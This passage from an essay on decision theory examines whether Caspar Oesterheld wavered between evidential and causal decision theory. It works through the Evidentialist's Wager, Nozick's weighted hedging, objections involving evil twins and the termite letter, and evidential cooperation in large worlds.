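He could avoid some of these difficulties by using the tickle defence to make EDT agree with CDT. But he is interested in EDT largely because it recommends taking one box and cooperating with a copy, so it would lose much of its appeal if it stopped doing so. He is weakly inclined to think that EDT is better than CDT in theory, but he suspects that people who tried to follow it would be more likely to do silly things.

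## Has Caspar Oesterheld wavered between the two theories?

Like Carlsmith, Caspar Oesterheld prefers EDT but takes its problems seriously, and he doesn't appear to have ever adopted CDT. He has admitted that Conitzer's bets limit one of his own results, helped to show that some learning programs end up taking both of Newcomb's boxes, and co-written a paper for people who can't decide between EDT and CDT. Most of his stated doubts, though, are not about EDT itself.

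To waver between EDT and CDT, someone has to doubt EDT itself and find CDT about as credible. She isn't wavering if she accepts EDT but doubts its advice in a particular case, or is unsure which version of it is right. Nor is she wavering if she acts on a theory she thinks is probably false because ignoring it would be very bad if it were true.

### Doubts about verdicts and versions

In June 2015, Oesterheld published *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. The post compared Newcomb's problem with the medical cases, in which most people reject the advice EDT seems to give. An evidentialist has to treat the two alike or explain the difference, and Oesterheld later worked with Treutlein on one explanation, a version of the tickle defence. The question is about verdicts in particular cases, and a good answer would leave EDT intact.

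In the title of a May 2017 post, Oesterheld questioned the other side: *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* The next month, *A comprehensive list of decision theories* (Oesterheld, 2017) named CDT and EDT as the two main competitors and listed many alternatives, some obscure and unpublished.

In September 2017, Oesterheld described naturalised induction, the task of forming beliefs about a physical world that contains the believer, as a challenge for both EDT and CDT. An agent has to work out which parts of the world are her before she can say what her choice causes or what it is evidence for. Since causalists face this task too, it gives nobody a reason to switch to CDT. A month later, he published the proposal that he also offered as a fix for Conitzer's bets.

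Oesterheld's plainest admissions are about which version of EDT to hold. When other researchers discussed his result about copies, he agreed that agents following his version coordinate poorly when they observe different things, and said he didn't see an evidential way for them to do it well. A fellow evidentialist described the version they both favoured as ordinary EDT with some form of updateless choice, and wasn't sure it worked. Oesterheld has also acknowledged that EDT has trouble with cases like transparent Newcomb.

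He has also made concessions to causalists. After he and Conitzer published the seller's offer in 2021, he agreed that a causalist might escape it by adding a rule to randomise whenever she is indifferent and randomising is free. This narrows the argument against CDT but gives no new reason to accept CDT.

### A wager for people who are unsure

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, which Oesterheld wrote with William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and two others, is the text most likely to suggest that he was undecided. It argues that an altruist who is fairly sure CDT is correct should usually do what EDT recommends. They circulated it as a working paper in 2019, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published the final version in 2021. MacAskill came up with the central argument, though Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman had each discovered it independently.

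They replace the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. One box certainly holds a single dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The other holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The number of lives she can save is:

| | Ten doses in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

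If the predictor is 99% reliable, then

V(one box) = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1.

Taking one box is better by 8.8 lives according to EDT, and taking both is better by one life according to CDT. If she is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and hedges by weighting each theory's advantage by her confidence in it, taking one box scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and taking both scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both. With no one else involved, she would need to be more than about 10% confident in EDT to take one.

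But the universe may contain many other people who reason as she does and face similar choices. Her taking one box is some evidence that they do too, and an altruist cares about the people they save. Suppose this evidence raises the probability that each of them takes one box by one percentage point. Each of them then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the evidential lead. The causal lead stays at one life, because nothing she does affects anyone else's boxes.

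| Other people whose choices correlate with hers | Lead of one box under EDT | That lead × 1% | Lead of both boxes under CDT × 99% | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 lives | 0.088 | 0.99 | Takes both |
| 100 | 17.6 lives | 0.176 | 0.99 | Takes both |
| 1,025 | 99 lives | 0.99 | 0.99 | Either |
| 10,000 | 888.8 lives | 8.888 | 0.99 | Takes one |

If the other people were exact copies of her, certain to choose as she does, eleven would be enough.

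MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is a modest requirement. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more human lives. If only one in a trillion of those people had to make such a choice and reasoned even slightly like her, there would be 10,000 of them. They grant that reasonable people will disagree about the true number. Future people would count only if they faced problems in which EDT and CDT disagree, with comparable stakes.

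The argument doesn't work for an egoist. Someone who wants only her own money gains nothing if strangers in another galaxy find a million dollars in their boxes.

### Nozick's weights

Robert Nozick had proposed something similar in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He noticed that people's willingness to take one box depends on how much money each box holds. Instead of choosing between the two theories, he suggested giving weight to both. Leaving aside other considerations he might include, the value of an act is then

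w × V(a) + (1 − w) × U(a),

where w is the weight of the evidential part.

In the usual problem, taking one box leads by $979,000 in news value, and taking both leads by $1,000 in causal expected utility. The agent therefore takes one box if w is more than about 0.1%. If the transparent box held $900,000 instead, taking one box would lead by only $80,000 in news value, and taking both would lead by $900,000 in causal expected utility. She would then take one box only if w were more than about 92%. So an agent can take one box in the first problem and both boxes in the second without changing her weights.

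The arithmetic is the same as in the wager, but Nozick thought that evidential and causal reasons both have real force, and he used w to measure the force of the evidential ones. The weights don't measure doubt, so someone could follow his rule while being quite certain that it is right. In 2016 MacAskill used the agent's confidence in each theory as the weights, which made hedging a response to uncertainty.

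### Should anyone hedge?

MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with variants of Newcomb's problem in which the choice matters according to only one of the theories. In one variant, the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque one may hold $1,000,000. With a 99% reliable predictor, both choices have a news value of $990,000, but taking both boxes is causally better by $980,000. Someone who is 90% confident in EDT loses nothing by EDT's standard if she takes both, and may gain a lot by CDT's.

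In the opposite case, the transparent box is empty. According to CDT, both choices are equally good, since an empty box adds nothing, but taking only the opaque box has $980,000 more news value. Even someone who is 90% confident in CDT should apparently take one box. But if she ought simply to follow whichever theory is correct, this kind of advice can't be right in both cases, because either choice is fine in the first case if EDT is correct and in the second if CDT is correct.

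They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that settles which theory is right, with arguments that convince everyone. It costs $5, and the agent will forget the book as soon as she has chosen. According to EDT, buying the book and taking one box is worse than taking one box straight away, and according to CDT, buying it and taking both is worse than just taking both. Yet it seems reckless not to spend the $5 when lives are at stake.

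These cases are persuasive as long as hedging is not in doubt, but MacAskill and colleagues call it an "open question" whether people should hedge. They claim only that if people should, they should generally do what EDT recommends. To weigh the two theories, an agent needs a further theory that tells her how, and she could be unsure about that one too. Instead of weighing them, she could follow the theory she finds most likely, which would have her take both boxes in the example with the medicine. If she hedges between that rule and weighing the theories, she needs yet another theory to tell her how, and so on without end.

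Oesterheld later made the same point to a reader, saying that the paper assumes people should hedge because the issue is contentious. The reader had complained about counting outcomes that a perfect predictor makes impossible, such as eleven doses. In the same reply, Oesterheld said he agreed if the reader meant that CDT makes no sense because it considers such outcomes.

### Can the theories' stakes be compared?

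Weighting the two leads assumes that a life saved according to EDT is worth the same as a life saved according to CDT. The corresponding assumption is controversial in ethics, where it's unclear how to compare how much five deaths matter on one moral theory with how much breaking a promise matters on another. The authors think the assumption is easier to defend for decision theories, because EDT and CDT tell people how to pursue their values, not what to value. An altruist who is unsure between them still has only one set of values, and the theories give her different probabilities for the same outcomes.

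One objection is that putting EDT and CDT on a common scale might unfairly favour EDT. A similar problem arises with total and average utilitarianism. If the two views agree about the value of helping the only person in a world, then in a world of a billion people, giving everyone that same benefit matters a billion times more on the total view than on the average view. Anyone who hedged between them would in effect be a total utilitarian.

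MacAskill and colleagues answer with an example in which correlation lowers EDT's stakes. An agent is raising money for charity and can take $10,000 from one box, along with whatever is in a second box, which a 99% reliable predictor has either filled with $20,000 or left empty. Her evil twin always makes the same choice with boxes that hold half as much, and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Without the twin, taking only the second box would have $9,600 more news value than taking both. With him, the difference is $4,800, while taking both is still $10,000 better in causal terms. If she is equally confident in both theories, she takes both boxes.

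This shows that EDT doesn't have to win. But the authors also say that such cases will be rare, because a choice that correlates with one person's will usually correlate with a great many others'. If so, EDT nearly always swamps CDT, much as the objection predicted. Whether that is a flaw in the method or a fact about the world depends on whether the two theories should be compared on a common scale.

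The problem is sharper if the universe is infinite. It would then contain infinitely many people just like the agent, and counting survivors could not rank the choices, because infinitely many people survive whichever choice they all make. The authors adopt a principle that compares two acts within ever larger regions centred on the agent, and ranks one higher if its expected value is greater in every region beyond a certain size. As the regions grow, the advantage of one-boxing under EDT increases without limit, while the advantage of two-boxing under CDT stays at one life. So any confidence in EDT above zero is enough for her to take one box, even if a life counts for a million times more under CDT. Some readers will take this as a reason not to hedge in this way.

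The principle also has drawbacks. It can favour one of two worlds merely because the people who benefit are closer to the agent, even if the same people exist in both worlds with the same welfare. The authors admit this, but note that the rival principles they consider either support the wager too or leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare.

### People who choose the opposite, and people who want the opposite

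Correlation between people's choices doesn't always favour taking one box. Some people might tend to take both boxes when the agent takes one, and if they outnumbered the people who choose as she does, taking both would be the better news. MacAskill and colleagues accept this and say that EDT would still decide the matter, but would now recommend two boxes. They see no reason to expect this situation, because someone with no evidence that she is unusual should assume that more people choose as she does than choose the opposite.

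Evil twins, who reason as an agent does but want the opposite, are a more difficult case. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that it would be a striking coincidence if these twins exactly balanced the people who share her values, so one side or the other will raise the stakes. But critics have pointed out that an imbalance she doesn't know about gives her no evidence, because the stakes depend on the balance she expects.

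Suppose there are 10,000 people with correlated choices, as in the last row of the table, and either all share her values or all have the opposite values. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, their contributions cancel out. One box then leads by only 8.8 lives under EDT, which is too few to stop her from taking both. To take one box, she must be more than about 55% confident that they share her values. With a million people, about 50.05% confidence would be enough.

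So the critics' objection succeeds only if her beliefs are almost perfectly balanced, and Oesterheld denies that they should be. He expects most evolved creatures to think that happiness is better than suffering, though he doesn't expect them to agree about what colour to paint a room. She also knows that at least one person, herself, reasons as she does and shares her values.

### What about a third theory?

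MacAskill and colleagues don't think the wager depends on EDT in particular. Functional decision theory also takes correlated choices into account, so someone unsure whether to follow it or CDT has the same reason to take one box.

Heighn, an online critic of the wager, agrees in *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies* that the argument still works for people with some confidence in functional decision theory, but claims that two of its premises fail. Heighn says the termite letter has an obvious right answer, and argues that if EDT clearly goes wrong there, it deserves no confidence, so there is nothing to hedge.

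This standard may be too strict, since most theories give some answer that someone thinks is wrong. In the same discussion, another participant quoted Oesterheld's remark that there is no agreed measure of how well a decision theory does. But the letter shows a problem with hedging. Suppose the predictor is infallible. According to EDT, paying is better by $999,000, and according to CDT, refusing is better by $1,000. A homeowner who weights these differences by her confidence in each theory pays if she gives EDT more than a 0.1% chance of being right. The same is true if the rest of her confidence is in functional decision theory, because paying is also no more than $1,000 worse according to that theory.

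So the method that leads her to take one box can also lead her to pay the predictor, even if she is 99% sure that paying is foolish. This holds even if no other homeowner's choice is correlated with hers. People who find EDT's advice about the letter unacceptable therefore have a reason to reject the wager. To reject it, they would have to give EDT almost no chance of being right, or stop weighing the theories in this way.

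### Cooperating with people far away

The wager is addressed to people who are mostly causalists. Oesterheld himself said in a February 2023 online comment that he was "partial to evidential decision theory." The phrase suggests that he preferred EDT without being certain of it, but it doesn't mean he found CDT equally good.

His longest-running application of EDT also suggests that he favours it. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from Hofstadter's claim that prisoners who think alike should cooperate. Oesterheld argued that if the universe is very large, some distant civilisations probably reason much as we do but care about different things, and that we make them more likely to take our values into account by taking theirs into account. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, and Oesterheld was still discussing it in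 a 2025 interview.

Suppose that two distant civilisations can each use their resources to produce 10 units of what they value, or compromise and produce 6 units for themselves and 6 for the other. If both compromise, each gets 12. A causalist never compromises, because she would lose 4 units and can't influence what the other civilisation does. An evidentialist compromises if the other civilisation is at least 67 percentage points more likely to compromise given that she does than given that she doesn't, since 0.67 times 6 units is slightly more than the 4 she gives up.

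The idea doesn't require EDT. When Oesterheld asked for comments on a draft in May 2017, he said it relied on alternatives to CDT, and listed functional and updateless decision theory alongside EDT. He could therefore have changed his mind about which of these was right and kept most of the argument, but he would have had to give it up if he had become a causalist.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea should guide action, at least for humans and early AI systems. In the model he sketches, agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. This would strengthen the wager by making evil twins less of a concern, but it would undermine the compromise, which needs a strong correlation between agents who want different things. If compromising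 raised the probability that the other civilisation would compromise by only 10 percentage points, an evidentialist would expect to gain 0.6 units and give up 4, so she would keep her resources, as a causalist would.
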